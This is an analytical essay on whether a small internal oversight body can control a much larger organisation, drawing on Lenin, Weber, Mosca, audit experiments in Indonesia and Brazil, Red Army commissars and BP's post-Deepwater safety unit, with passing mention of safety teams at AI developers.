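# Whether a small internal oversight body can control a much larger organisation

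## The question and the argument for a small oversight body

An oversight body is a group inside an organisation that checks what everyone else there does and, where it has the power, corrects it, but does none of the productive work itself. Ruling parties have set up such bodies inside states and armies. Banks and other regulated firms also have them, and some AI developers now employ people with a similar task. The overseers are usually far fewer than the people they oversee. The open question is whether such a small group can control a much larger organisation and, if so, under what conditions.

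Lenin (1923), in *How We Should Reorganise the Workers' and Peasants' Inspection*, proposed cutting the staff of the Soviet state inspectorate to three or four hundred people, screened for conscientiousness and knowledge of the state machinery. He wanted to join this smaller staff to an enlarged party commission whose members would help supervise state bodies, from the highest to the local.

The full design has three features: small size, presence in every unit, and power over appointments. The overseers make up perhaps one in a hundred of the staff, few enough for someone to pick them individually and for them to know one another. Every unit has an embedded overseer, who works there daily but whose reporting line runs to the oversight body and not to the head of the unit. A reporting line determines whom a person answers to and who decides their pay, promotion and dismissal. Power over appointments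 is the right to choose, veto, promote or remove the people who hold posts, which gives the body some control even over staff whose daily work no overseer looks at.

Lenin's plan called for a small body with some presence in the offices it oversaw, though it did not assign an overseer to each one. The body would have no power to appoint the officials it inspected. Lenin relied on rank instead, proposing that the new commission members have the same rights as members of the party's Central Committee.

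A hypothetical company has 5,000 staff in 50 units of 100, with one overseer embedded in each unit. If the overseers earn the same as everyone else, they cost about 1 per cent of the payroll. An overseer who spent an entire forty-hour week watching people work could give each person in the unit 24 minutes.

### What "control" can mean

Control can mean knowing what happens in the organisation, being able to stop it, or steering what the organisation does. People can easily switch between these meanings mid-argument, and an oversight body can achieve one kind of control without the others.

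Suppose three units of the invented company each have an overseer. The first reads every design document and sits in every meeting, so she knows what the unit is doing, but nobody has to do anything she asks. The second holds one of the two keys needed to release a product. This gives him stop authority, the right to halt an activity without the consent of those who run it, but he cannot follow the technical arguments and so uses it more or less blindly. The third halts nothing and reads little, but she steers the unit through her seat on the promotion committee. After five years, people who share her priorities hold the senior posts, and the unit's everyday decisions tend to reflect those priorities.

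The German sociologist Max Weber (1922), in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, defined power as the probability that a person in a social relationship can carry out his own will despite resistance, whatever that probability rests on. His chapter *The Types of Authority and Imperative Co-ordination* deals with the narrower probability that a given group of people will obey commands from a given source, which excludes other ways of exercising power or influence. A stop order is such a command, but much steering happens without commands, as when the woman on the promotion committee influences others without ordering anyone to do anything.

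Both definitions are probabilities, which is the right way to think about an oversight body. Control depends on how likely a project is to halt, so a charter clause that allows overseers to halt it is not enough. Suppose (the figures are made up) that the fifty overseers learn of 60 per cent of serious faults in time, and that their order to stop takes effect half the time. They then stop 30 per cent of serious faults. If better access raises the 60 per cent to 90 but their orders take effect no more often, they stop 45 per cent, so more than half of serious faults still go through even though the body is very well informed.

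### What an oversight body is not

Line managers also watch people, halt work and decide promotions, but they answer for output. A manager who stops a project has to explain why the product is late, and an overseer does not, or at least not in the same way. This freedom is the reason to have a separate body. It is also a reason for managers to resent that body, since they have to answer for delays caused by someone else's caution.

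An outside regulator shares that freedom and is much more independent, because the company cannot dismiss the regulator's staff or cut their budget. But it lacks daily contact with the company. It mostly sees what the company hands over or what the law lets it demand, and it tends to see it late. An internal overseer has that daily contact but is paid by the company it oversees.

A research team that studies safety may understand the dangers better than anyone else in the organisation and still have no authority over anyone. It can warn, publish and persuade, so in Weber's terms it has influence but not command. A "safety team" at an AI developer may be a research group, an oversight body, or some of each, so the name is a poor guide to whether the team has authority.

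### Principals, agents and trustees

Economists call the underlying difficulty a principal-agent problem. The agent works on behalf of the principal and usually knows more about the work. If the two want different things, the agent can cut corners or withhold a bad result, and the principal has trouble telling bad luck from bad faith. The principal can watch the agent, make the agent's rewards depend on good conduct, or choose an agent who already wants the right things. The design uses all three remedies, since embedded overseers do the watching and appointment power covers both the rewards and the choosing.

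But overseers are agents too. The board of the invented company is the principal of both the 5,000 staff and the fifty overseers, and it may understand an overseer's daily work no better than an engineer's. It must still trust people who know more than it does. Adding the oversight body shifts part of that problem to a smaller group, which helps only if that group is easier to choose well and keep honest.

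Rulers were making this bet long before economists described it. Weber's essay *Bureaucracy* treats permanent offices with fixed jurisdictions as the historical exception. In the ancient Orient, in the Germanic and Mongolian empires and in many feudal states, the ruler carried out the most important measures through personal trustees, companions or court servants. The embedded overseer is partly an employee with a job description and partly a trustee whose standing in the unit depends on the confidence of someone outside it.

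### Why a few might control many

The best general reason for optimism comes from Gaetano Mosca, an Italian political scientist who thought that an organised minority inevitably dominates an unorganised majority. He argued that each member of the majority stands alone against the whole minority, so the minority only has to fight one person at a time. "A hundred men acting uniformly in concert" will therefore beat a thousand who are not in accord. The smaller group also finds it easier to act in concert because it has fewer members.

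Small groups coordinate more easily because they have far fewer pairs of people who might need to understand each other. A hundred people form 4,950 pairs and a thousand form 499,500, so a tenfold increase in people brings about a hundredfold increase in pairs. In the invented company, the fifty overseers form 1,225 pairs, while the staff form about 12.5 million. Not every pair needs to talk, and hierarchy exists largely to avoid that, but fifty people can still meet in one room and agree on something in a morning.

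Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century politician, made much the same point as advice to people who wanted to resist. In the passage that Harper's reprinted in *Burke on Why Men of Good Will Must Unite* (2007), he wrote that people with links to one another can quickly spread the alarm about an evil plan and oppose it together, while scattered people can hardly confer, let alone resist. He added that they must know each other's principles and talents and be used to working together, a condition that fifty overseers who share a job title and meet once a year do not satisfy.

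Mosca's argument applies less well to a company than it first seems, because a company's staff are not an unorganised majority. They have managers, shared deadlines, common friends and a common interest in shipping the product. Inside any one unit, a hundred people who work together every day face a single overseer, who is in the position of Mosca's isolated individual. The oversight body has the advantage of being organised only when it acts as a whole. The lone overseer shares that advantage only if they can quickly call on the other forty-nine members and the hundred staff know it.

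The obvious doubt about a small oversight body is that it will know too little. Mosca's argument is about who wins a contest of wills, and the many may lose every such contest and still know more than the few. A hundred engineers know things about their work that one overseer with 24 minutes a week for each of them will never find out. Mosca's account of how rulers fall strengthens this doubt. Mosca (1939), in *On the Ruling Class*, argued that ruling classes decline when the capacities through which they rose lose their importance, as the Roman aristocracy did once it was no longer the only source of officers, administrators and governors. He also thought that in highly advanced societies specialised knowledge becomes a political force, mainly through its practical uses. In a technical company the staff have that knowledge, and they can keep it to themselves without conspiring. Mosca wrote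 that the Druids of Gaul knew the Greek alphabet but refused to let anyone write down their sacred literature. A unit that never documents its work has a similar hold over its overseer, whether or not anyone intended it.

Defenders of the design can fairly reply that overseers need to know only enough about the few things that could go badly wrong, not everything the staff know. Being present while the staff work should help overseers find those things. Whether this reply succeeds depends on the work and the people involved.

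### The argument in six premises

1. A few people can check enough of what matters.
2. Presence in the units gives overseers information, and the chance to intervene in time, at a bearable cost.
3. Power over careers makes staff comply.
4. Overseers stay loyal to their purpose.
5. The body stays small and effective.
6. Those above the body want it to exercise control, even against themselves.

If all six are true, a small body can control a much larger organisation in every sense of the word. All six are worth taking seriously, though none is obviously true.

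Premise 1 depends on which decisions could cause harm. If the harm that the invented company might do comes from ten large decisions a year, fifty people can study each one at length. But they cannot do that if any of ten thousand small decisions could cause it, so they will have to choose which ones to examine before they know which are harmful.

Premise 2 includes a claim about the burden of oversight, and Lenin anticipated an objection to it. Critics would say that the commission's members would wander around the institutions, cause disorder everywhere and distract employees from their routine work. He called the source of the objection malicious and said that it did not deserve a reply, though he conceded that the leadership would need years of persistent effort to make the new arrangement run smoothly. The objection does deserve a serious reply, because an overseer who asks good questions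 takes up the time of the people best able to answer them, who are often the people the unit can least spare.

The problem with premise 3 is that organisations deliberately protect careers. Weber held that people obey for reasons ranging from habit to calculated advantage, and appointment power works mostly through calculation. Yet Weber (1922), in the extract *Max Weber on Bureaucracy*, also observed that bureaucracies try to give officials a secure position, orderly advancement and provision for old age, and to eliminate a superior's arbitrary power over a subordinate. The more fully an organisation does this, the less an overseer's disapproval can harm anyone's career. In a private company, the labour market also weakens the overseer's power, since an engineer with three other offers has little to fear from a veto on her promotion.

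Lenin relied on screening and high pay for premise 4. These may secure good people at the start, but Mosca gives a reason to worry that they will change later. He thought that a change of surroundings alters a person's moral qualities much more than their intellect, and that people such as sailors and mountaineers grow indifferent to a danger when those they live with speak of it with indifference. An embedded overseer works every day among people who are used to the risk that the overseer is there to worry about.

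Premise 5 is also about time. Lenin was trying to shrink an existing body that had been allowed to become larger than he thought useful. He believed that fewer and better people would do the work more efficiently.

Premise 6 may be the hardest to secure by design, because the people it binds would have to secure it. Lenin wanted members of the commission to attend meetings of the Political Bureau, the party's inner leadership, and to let nobody's authority, including that of the General Secretary, Stalin, stop them from asking questions and verifying documents. The article has no provision for what the members should do if Stalin refused.

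The three senses of control depend on different sets of these premises. Knowing what happens requires premises 1, 2, 4 and 5: enough checking, useful presence, honest overseers and a body that still functions. It does not require power over careers, which may even get in the way, since people who fear for their jobs hide their mistakes. Stopping the right things at the right moment requires those four and premise 6, because otherwise the chief executive could cancel a stop order the next morning. A veto used without knowing what is happening requires less, but it halts good work along with bad. Steering requires all six. Overseers who steer through promotions can read fewer documents, but they still have to find out who deserves promotion, and the staff have to care about being promoted.

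More ambitious forms of control require more premises to hold. If each premise had an 80 per cent chance of holding, independently of the rest, the four required for knowing would all hold about 41 per cent of the time, the five for stopping about 33 per cent, and the six for steering about 26 per cent. The premises are surely not independent. Leaders who want no real control will tend to pick pliable overseers and also let the body decay, so the premises should often fail together or hold together. This makes the joint chances somewhat better than these figures, but knowing remains the most likely to be achieved and steering the least. If premise 3 failed, steering would fail too, but knowing and stopping would be largely unaffected, while the failure of premise 4 would damage all three.

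## How much a few people can check

Premise 1 is that a few people can check enough of what matters. There are two reasons to doubt this in the hypothetical company of 5,000 staff and fifty overseers. News from the units passes through several managers before it reaches the board, and each may change it. The company also makes far more decisions than fifty people have time to read about.

### What layers of management do to a message

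Control loss is the share of an instruction or report that managers lose or distort as they pass it along. *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (Williamson, 1967) treats control as the fraction *a* of a superior's intentions that a subordinate carries out. If *a* is the same at every level, a fraction *a*ⁿ of an instruction survives *n* handovers.

Suppose the chief executive of the invented company gives an instruction that passes through a division head, a unit head and a team leader to an engineer. If each of the four handovers preserves 90 per cent of the instruction, 0.9⁴, or 66 per cent, reaches the engineer. About a third is lost even though nobody in the chain has done badly. At 80 per cent per handover, only 41 per cent would reach the engineer.

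Reports lose information in the same way as they pass up the organisation. The economist Kenneth Boulding told the American Economic Association that the larger and more authoritarian an organisation is, the more likely its leaders are to live in "purely imaginary worlds". Williamson built his model to show that this was plausible.

An embedded overseer who reports straight to the board passes information on only once, so 90 per cent of it arrives, compared with 66 per cent through management. This is the arithmetical case for a separate reporting line. But the overseer can report only what she knows. If she has found out half of what the engineers know about a fault, 45 per cent reaches the board. She would have to know roughly 73 per cent for the board to learn as much as it does through management.

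The overseer's reports are still useful because they may contain what the managers left out. If she and the managers lose information independently of each other, the board receives about 81 per cent of it. That assumption is generous, because an engineer who plays down a fault to his team leader will probably play it down to the overseer too. And if an overseer files a false report, it will reach the board almost unchanged because the reporting line is short.

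The formula also assumes that people talk only to their boss and their subordinates. *Control loss and Fayol's gangplanks* derives control loss from a theory of social influence in networks and shows that ties between people at the same level can limit it. For example, two unit heads who talk to each other may find they received different versions of the same instruction. The benefit of these ties depends on superiors keeping their influence over their immediate subordinates, because colleagues can also talk each other out of following an instruction.

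Calvo and Wellisz (1978) showed in *Supervision, Loss of Control, and the Optimum Size of the Firm* that whether control loss limits a firm's size depends on how supervision works. The height of the hierarchy may limit the firm's size if employees can tell when someone is monitoring them, but not if they can't.

The overseer in the first example can give each person in her unit 24 minutes a week. If she always visits on Tuesday at ten, she gets careful work only at that time. If nobody knows when she will look or which piece of work she will pick, her checks affect the whole week, because she might examine any hour of it. A small body can therefore influence much more work than it looks at, but it has to keep its choices secret. That is difficult for someone who sits in the same office as the people she checks and whose calendar they can probably see.

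Calvo and Wellisz also found a case for paying people at higher levels more, even when they are essentially identical to the people below them. The reason is presumably that a careless supervisor does more damage than a careless worker. The same reasoning would support Lenin's wish to pay his inspectors well.

### Random checks as a deterrent

Unpredictable checks work by making rule-breaking not worth the risk. Let g be what someone gains by breaking a rule, p the chance that the overseers detect it, and F the penalty if they do. Breaking the rule brings no expected net gain if p × F is at least g. A body too small to raise p can in principle compensate with a larger F.

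In the invented company, the fifty overseers each make 200 checks a year, for a total of 10,000. An overseer who works 1,800 hours a year has nine hours for each check, enough to look seriously at a decision. If the staff make 200,000 decisions a year, p is 5 per cent, and the penalty must be at least 20 times the gain.

A few overseers may be able to deter petty, repeated wrongs. Someone who skips a required test to save an afternoon gains little, and losing an annual bonus could easily cost them twenty times as much. The average employee also makes 40 decisions a year, and one who breaks the rule every time has an 87 per cent chance of being checked at least once.

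The condition becomes harder to meet as the gain grows, because an employer's penalties are limited. Suppose dismissal would cost an engineer half a year's pay before he found an equally good job. A 5 per cent chance of dismissal then costs him about nine days' pay on average, so it would not deter a violation that gained him more. This assumes that every check finds any violation present. If overseers notice only half of the violations they look at, p falls to 2.5 per cent and the penalty must be 40 times the gain.

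The idea that the right combination of monitoring and punishment can control corruption goes back at least to Gary Becker and George Stigler in 1974, as Olken (2007) notes in *Monitoring Corruption*. He adds that it could fail in practice if the monitors take bribes, because more monitoring may then only move money from one official to another. He designed an experiment to test whether checks reduce wrongdoing where monitors might take bribes.

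### Two tests with public money

Olken worked in 608 villages in East and Central Java, each about to surface a dirt road with money from a national programme. The average project cost roughly $8,900. He assigned audits randomly by subdistrict. After receiving their funding but before starting to build, 283 villages learned that the central government's audit agency would certainly audit them. The auditors would also read their findings aloud at an open village meeting. The other villages faced the usual audit chance of about 4 per cent.

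Measuring theft took more effort than announcing audits. Olken sent engineers to dig ten core samples out of each road, collected prices from local suppliers, and had surveyors ask workers what the project had paid them. He used this information to estimate what each road had cost, then compared the estimate with what the village claimed to have spent. He also had four 60-metre test roads built to measure how much sand and gravel is lost without theft.

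Missing spending averaged 27.7 per cent in the villages without a guaranteed audit and 19.2 per cent in those with one, a relative drop of about 30 per cent. The estimate is a little fragile. With one set of statistical controls, the effect on the roads alone shrank to 4.8 percentage points and could have been due to chance, although the effect held up when Olken included the culverts and walls that went with the roads. An audit cost about $335 per village and reduced theft by about $468, so it more or less paid for itself even without counting the benefits of a better road.

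The threat of an audit seems to have been enough to reduce the amount of money that went missing. Villages that auditors visited during construction had no less money missing than those that only expected a visit afterwards. This supports the claim that checks can influence work nobody has yet examined.

Nearly a fifth of the money still went missing even when an audit was certain. The auditors reported problems in 90 per cent of the villages, but these were mostly procedural, such as incorrectly kept ledgers (in half of the villages) or ignored tendering rules (in 38 per cent). A missing receipt is suspicious, but it does not prove theft, and prosecutions of village officials were rare. So p in the inspection condition is the product of the chance that someone checks, the chance that the check finds the wrong, and the chance that the evidence is strong enough to punish someone. Olken had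 raised only the first to 100 per cent. Village heads who faced an election within two years had more to lose from exposure, and he estimated that audits reduced missing spending in their villages to about 6 per cent.

Some of the wrongdoing also seems to have moved into hiring. The auditors examined records and construction sites but did not ask who had got the jobs. In audited villages, relatives of the project head became 14 percentage points more likely to work on the road for pay, and relatives of village officials 8 points more likely. Only 30 per cent of all households had someone working on it. Olken notes that this may not be corruption, since an anxious official might hire relatives because he trusts them to work hard. But officials' relatives were also more likely to get the better-paid skilled jobs, which makes the innocent explanation less convincing.

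Brazil provides evidence on a larger scale, where the chance of a check was much smaller. Since 2003 its comptroller-general's office, the CGU, has chosen municipalities by public lottery and audited their use of federal money. By February 2015 it had completed 2,241 audits in 1,949 municipalities, each time sending 10 to 15 auditors for one to two weeks. The chance of an audit averaged 1.3 per cent per lottery and ranged from 8.6 to 26.4 per cent over a mayor's term, depending on the state. Mayors could not work out the chance over their term in advance, because the number of lotteries varied with the federal budget. This is fairly close to the favourable case in Calvo and Wellisz, in which people cannot tell when someone is monitoring them.

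The lottery sometimes picked the same municipality again. In *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2017) used audits from between 2006 and 2013 to compare municipalities that the CGU was auditing for the first time with those it had audited before. Those with a previous audit had 7.9 per cent fewer acts of corruption. The researchers also tested whether audits merely taught mayors to hide corruption better, and found no support for this.

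The 7.9 per cent figure measures only what the experience of a past audit adds, not the effect of the whole programme, because Avis and colleagues compared municipalities that all faced the same audit lottery. Even those without that experience had often heard about audits elsewhere. Where there was a local AM radio station, each additional neighbour that the CGU had audited reduced corruption by 7.5 per cent, while there was no such effect in municipalities without local media. Olken, by contrast, compared an almost certain audit with an unlikely one, so the two results do not show that audits work much better in Java than in Brazil.

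An experiment by Zamboni and Litschig, described by Avis and colleagues, offers a better comparison with Olken. The CGU told 120 Brazilian municipalities that it would audit 30 of them in a year's time, which raised their chance of being audited by about 20 percentage points. The share of local purchasing processes that involved waste or corruption fell by about 20 per cent. Apparently, a body that cannot check everything can still achieve a good deal with a modest chance of an audit. Olken similarly suggested that auditing a quarter or half of the villages might bring most of the benefit at much lower cost.

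The penalty mattered in Brazil too. Past audits made a police crackdown or a mayor's conviction about 20 per cent more likely, mostly in places with their own court district. Avis and colleagues fitted a model of mayors' behaviour to the data and attributed 72 per cent of the fall in corruption to fear of legal consequences. In their simulations, a 10 per cent rise in legal penalties reduced corruption by about as much as a 10 per cent rise in the chance of an audit did for mayors in their second term.

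Both studies support premise 1 for wrongs that are frequent and leave traces that someone can measure later, such as the sand in a road or the invoices in a file. Each theft does little enough damage that punishing it afterwards is tolerable. The auditors in both studies also came from a central agency, and their pay did not depend on the people they audited, as it does for some internal overseers.

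Checks may not make an organisation more careful. In the Brazilian data, a previous audit had no detectable effect on mismanagement, such as badly filled-in documents or poorly stored medical equipment, which the CGU recorded separately from corruption. Deterrence depends on people knowing that they are doing wrong, and those who make honest mistakes have no reason to think that the penalty applies to them.

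### Decisions that nobody can take back

Random checks do much worse when the danger comes from a few irreversible decisions. Suppose that ten of the invented company's 200,000 decisions in a year could each cause irreparable damage. If the overseers checked 5 per cent of decisions, they would see none of the ten in about six years out of ten. A bigger penalty helps little, because it does not undo the damage and is unlikely to be large enough to deter. With a one-in-twenty chance of a check, the penalty would have to be about twenty times the gain from the decision. That gain may be a product launch that makes someone's career, and no employer can impose a penalty twenty times as large. The person deciding may also sincerely believe that the product is safe.

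The usual answer is mandatory review, which requires the overseers to approve every decision of a given class before it takes effect. The check therefore comes early enough to prevent the harm. Perhaps its greatest advantage over deterrence is that it can catch honest mistakes as well as deliberate violations. Because it does not depend on fear of punishment, the size of the penalty also matters much less.

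But someone has to decide which decisions are high-stakes. Suppose 4,000 of the 200,000 are, and the units that label them mislabel one in ten of these as routine. The overseers review all 3,600 that the units declare, which leaves 6,400 checks for the other 196,400 decisions. Each of those has about a 3.3 per cent chance of being checked, so the overseers will see about 13 of the 400 mislabelled decisions.

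Mandatory review is still much better than random checks alone in this example, since the overseers now see about 3,613 of the 4,000 high-stakes decisions instead of about 200. But the remaining 387 are unlikely to be a random selection, because a unit has more reason to mislabel a decision when it fears a refusal. Suppose 40 of the 4,000 decisions are dangerous and the units mislabel half of those. The body could report that it had reviewed 90 per cent of all high-stakes decisions, even though it had seen only about half of the dangerous ones.

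The inspection condition also applies to punishing false labels, but the penalty has to be larger. The overseers look at only 3.3 per cent of the decisions labelled routine, so the penalty for a false label would have to be about 31 times the gain to deter it. A unit can also keep a large decision out of the class without a false label, by splitting it into twenty small ones that each look harmless alone.

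The overseers could do the labelling themselves. If they split the 200,000 decisions between them and spent two minutes reading a summary of each, it would take each overseer about 133 hours a year. At nine hours per check, that is the time she needs for roughly 15 of her 200 checks. This seems worthwhile if the summaries show what is at stake. But the units write the summaries, so it works only to the extent that a misleading summary is harder to write than a misleading label. The most consequential decisions may also have no summary, because nobody at the time regarded them as decisions.

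Labels are harder to manipulate when they rest on facts outside the unit's control. A rule that covers every purchase above a certain sum, or every change that affects more than a certain number of customers, leaves less room for interpretation than one that covers "significant risks". But people who want to cheat can still be expected to study the rule and move to whatever it leaves unmeasured. In the villages Olken studied, officials reported prices for sand, rocks and labour that were close to the true ones, which an auditor could easily have looked up. Practically all the missing money was in the quantities, which an auditor could verify only by digging.

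Units may also declare too many decisions high-stakes. A manager can declare a decision high-stakes so that the overseer will share any blame for it. If the units declared 20,000 decisions a year, the fifty overseers would have four and a half hours for each instead of nine, and no time left for random checks. The rule therefore has to discourage needless declarations without making anyone hesitate over a necessary one, which is difficult.

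### Patrols and alarms

Overseers can rely partly on others to find problems. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) describes two ways the United States Congress can supervise government agencies. In a "police patrol", Congress looks for violations itself. With a "fire alarm", it sets up procedures that let private interests report when an agency is not doing what Congress wants, and waits for reports. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that the fire alarm is more efficient, and that legislators who seem passive may still be overseeing agencies.

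Relying on staff to report problems appeals to a small oversight body because the people who know most about the work are already on the payroll. Suppose that five colleagues know about each of the 400 mislabelled decisions. If each colleague has a 5 per cent chance of telling an overseer, the chance that at least one of them does so is 23 per cent, and the overseers hear of about 90 of the 400, compared with the 13 found by random checks. Even if each colleague had a 1 per cent chance of speaking up, the overseers would hear of about 20.

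These figures are too optimistic. Following up a complaint takes time, and many complaints will be mistaken or malicious. The five colleagues also do not decide independently, since whatever frightens one probably frightens the others. If the whole team believes the unit head punishes complainers, five witnesses may be no more likely than one to produce a complaint.

Olken's experiment tested monitoring by villagers as well as by auditors. In about two thirds of the villages, chosen at random and independently of the audits, he sent out 300 or 500 written invitations to the meetings where project officials account for their spending. In Java it is rude to attend such a meeting without an invitation, and the village head normally decides who gets one. Attendance rose by about 40 per cent, but the overall effect on missing money was too small to distinguish from zero.

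That average combined two very different results. In the villages that received invitations alone, missing wages fell by between 14 and 22 percentage points, depending on the statistical method, but missing materials did not fall at all. The villagers do not seem to have lacked information, since their suspicions tracked padding in the cost of materials better than they tracked missing wages. Olken's preferred explanation is that workers came to the meetings to fight for their own pay, whereas everyone shared an interest in the quality of the road, so no one in particular took responsibility for it.

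This makes alarms less reliable for detecting diffuse risks. McCubbins and Schwartz could assume that a private interest with a grievance against an agency would complain. In a company, the staff who know about a dangerous product may not be the people it would hurt. They will complain about an unfair bonus long before they complain about a small chance of harm to strangers, unless the oversight body gives them a reason to do otherwise.

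Villagers must also dare to complain. In half of the villages that received invitations, Olken attached an anonymous comment form to them, which villagers could return to a sealed box. He randomly chose whether schoolchildren took the forms home or neighbourhood heads, who had ties to the village government, handed them out. Forms sent through schools reduced missing spending by 5 to 9 percentage points, depending on the method, although not every estimate was statistically significant. Forms handed out by neighbourhood heads had no such effect. They also came back with more favourable comments, even though more money was missing in those villages, apparently because the heads had given them to people who liked the project.

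Adding the forms to the invitations did not make villagers more likely to raise corruption at the meetings. It did make them more likely to act on it there, for instance by demanding money back or replacing a supplier, although this remained rare. Olken suggests that the villagers already knew about the problems and learned from the forms that others agreed with them. If so, an oversight body might benefit from telling staff how many complaints it has received about an issue, without revealing who made them. Staff will also draw conclusions from what happens to people who complain openly, such as the safety researchers AI developers have dismissed.

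Patrols and alarms can interfere with each other when an organisation has both. In *Monitoring Corruption*, which builds on Olken's experiment and shares the main title of his paper, Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020) found that inviting villagers to take part had a large effect on missing spending where there was no audit, but no effect where there was one. They argue that credible monitoring from above can make people less willing to monitor for themselves.

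If the same thing happened in the invented company, sending in overseers could leave the board knowing less than before. Suppose staff decide that spotting problems is now the overseers' job, and each colleague's chance of speaking up drops from 5 per cent to 1 per cent. The overseers would hear of about 70 fewer mislabelled decisions a year, which is more than five times the number their random checks would find.

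## Placing overseers inside each unit

Premise 2 is that placing overseers in the units gives them information and the chance to intervene in time, at a bearable cost. An overseer who works in a unit every day sees far more of it than an auditor who comes once a year. But the people around her can also learn what she notices, and if she can hurt their careers or delay their work, they have a reason to use that knowledge to hide things from her. Whether she learns more than the auditor depends on how the organisation sets up her job.

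### Three choices about the job

An organisation that wants overseers close to the work has to decide whether they are based in a unit or visit it, whom they answer to, and what they can do when they object to what they see.

The fifty overseers of the invented company could each settle in one unit of 100 people. For the same money, they could form five travelling teams of ten, each spending about five weeks a year with each unit it covers. A resident learns things that nobody writes down, such as that a team repeated a test until it passed, or that the most experienced engineer has stopped coming to design meetings. Bank supervisors post resident examiners, and nuclear regulators post resident inspectors, in the hope of gaining this kind of knowledge. A visiting team misses most of it, but ten people can go through records that one person would never finish, and a unit cannot easily isolate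 them. A unit that expects visitors can postpone doubtful work to the 47 weeks when they are away, while a unit with a resident has to move awkward conversations away from her.

An overseer who answers to the head of the unit will probably hear a lot, because staff know that their boss controls where the information goes. For the same reason, little of it leaves the unit. Suppose staff tell her about 80 per cent of their problems and the unit head lets her pass on a quarter of what she hears. The board then learns of 20 per cent. If she answers to the oversight body instead, staff might tell her about only 40 per cent, but if 90 per cent of that reaches the board, it learns of 36 per cent. With these figures, the separate reporting line is better as long as staff tell her more than about 22 per cent of their problems. Having her answer to both is a poor compromise if the unit head writes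 half of her appraisal, because she then has a reason to soften her reports, while staff still assume that whatever they tell her will reach the board.

Staff have the least reason to hide things from an overseer who can only advise, because they can ignore her disapproval, but they can do so even when she is right. If the unit needs her signature before it can proceed, it has to bring its work to her. But whoever writes the papers she receives will be trying to get that signature, and once she has signed, she has a stake in the decision having been sound. Authority to stop work does not give her that stake, but she has to find the problem herself, show that it is serious and take the blame for the delay. Staff also gain by keeping the problem from her until stopping is no longer practical.

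The overseers' questions take up little of the company's time. If each of the fifty overseers takes an hour a week from each of ten people, that is 500 hours a week, or a quarter of one per cent of the company's working time. Waiting for signatures is a bigger burden. The 4,000 high-stakes decisions a year in the earlier example come to 80 per unit, and if each waits two days, the delays in each unit add up to 160 days a year, though many would overlap. A company can probably tolerate these delays, but an army in battle may not be able to.

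### The commissars of the Red Army

Between 1918 and 1942, the Red Army gave political overseers power over its commanders three times and withdrew it each time. In 1918 the Bolsheviks were fighting a civil war with few trained officers, so they recruited men who had served the tsar. They attached party representatives, called commissars, to these commanders, and orders needed both signatures. The Presidium of the Supreme Soviet's *Abolition of Military Commissars* (1942), the decree that ended the system, traces it to distrust of these officers, who did not believe that Soviet rule would last.

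The countersignature suited that problem quite well, because a commissar who knew little about tactics could still refuse an order that made sense only as treason. But as the army trained its own officers, the second signature became harder to justify. *A Comparative Historical Analysis of the Views of Anglo-American and Soviet Historians* (Bruz, 2025) surveys what historians have written about the commissars. Leonard Schapiro, one of the Western historians it covers, thought the army had prudently moved away from dual command after 1924. By 1934 commanders had sole command, with a deputy responsible only for political work.

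Stalin brought the commissars back in May 1937. Under that August's statute, commander and commissar both signed every order, although it went out in the commander's name. They shared responsibility for the unit's combat readiness, weapons and supplies. They also jointly assessed its officers and decided or proposed whom to appoint, promote and remove. Kliment Voroshilov, who headed the defence ministry, explained the change by the army's growing stock of equipment and the soldiers' rising cultural and political needs. The Western historians in Bruz's survey mostly connect the commissars' return with Stalin's distrust of his officers and the purge that was about to begin.

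The overseers were purged too. According to figures that Bruz takes from two Western historians, the purge removed at least 20,000 political workers, including all 17 army commissars, 25 of the 28 corps commissars and 34 of the 36 brigade commissars. In April 1938 *Red Star*, the army's newspaper, complained that many commissars were still passive spectators of the specialists' work, or mere appendages to their commanders.

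On paper, the commissars had everything the design requires: they lived in the unit, answered to the party, held a veto and had a say over careers. Their passivity is still understandable, because a commissar who signed an order shared the blame if it went wrong, and one who denounced a traitor might have to explain why he had not noticed sooner. Timothy Colton, another historian in the survey, concluded that some commissars helped the purge and some obstructed it, but most tried to survive it.

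*Commissars Converted into Political Deputies*, a decree of the Presidium of the Supreme Soviet, restored single command in August 1940 on the grounds that the commissars had fulfilled their basic tasks and the commanders had grown stronger. The heavy losses in the war against Finland, which had ended five months earlier, were probably a better reason, though they do not appear in the decree.

Single command lasted eleven months. Less than four weeks after Germany invaded in June 1941, the Presidium of the Supreme Soviet reinstated the commissars. Its *Political Administration of the Red Army* (1941) justified this by the extra burden that war placed on commanders, who needed help with military as well as political work. The commissar had to help the commander and strengthen his authority, but also keep rigid control over how the unit carried out the high command's orders, so a sensible commander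 would be careful about what he told him.

The October 1942 decree that ended the arrangement praised the commanders' devotion and experience. It also conceded that the commissars could become "a drag" on the running of the troops and were themselves in a false position. Political deputies stayed on under the commander, and the army was to move the most capable commissars into command posts. TIME's *No More Commissars* predicted that this would supply thousands of officers to replace those who had died that summer. Placing overseers in units therefore uses people who could often run units themselves, a loss that payroll figures don't include.

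John Erickson, a historian of the Soviet high command, thought that Yan Gamarnik, who ran the army's political administration before 1937, had misread Stalin by letting the political officers' power decline, but that this certainly made the army more effective. His judgement is plausible but hard to test, because Stalin restored the commissars twice, just before a purge of the officers and just after a surprise invasion, when the army would have done badly anyway. The Soviet counter-offensive at Stalingrad began six weeks after he abolished their post, but by then the army also had more experience and would probably have done better anyway.

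The effect on loyalty is even less clear. Several of the Western historians say the commissars' task was to guarantee the officers' loyalty, but that does not show that they succeeded. Bruz thinks these historians neglected the commissars' political education of the troops, and that it was quite effective. If he is right, the commissars may have won more loyalty by teaching than by countersigning orders. Even so, Eurasia Daily Monitor's *Concerned About Army's Loyalty, Putin Boosts Role of Political Commissars* reports that Russia's political officers are again taking on a wider role, which some commanders are likely to see as encroaching on their authority.

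### BP after Deepwater Horizon

In April 2010 an accident on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 people and polluted much of the Gulf of Mexico. That September BP announced a new Safety and Operational Risk function (S&OR). According to BP's *Dudley Sets Up New Safety and Risk Unit* (2010), S&OR would place its own technical experts in operating units such as refineries and exploration projects, audit those units against common standards, and have authority to intervene in all of BP's technical activities. Its head, Mark Bly, would report directly to the incoming chief executive, Bob Dudley.

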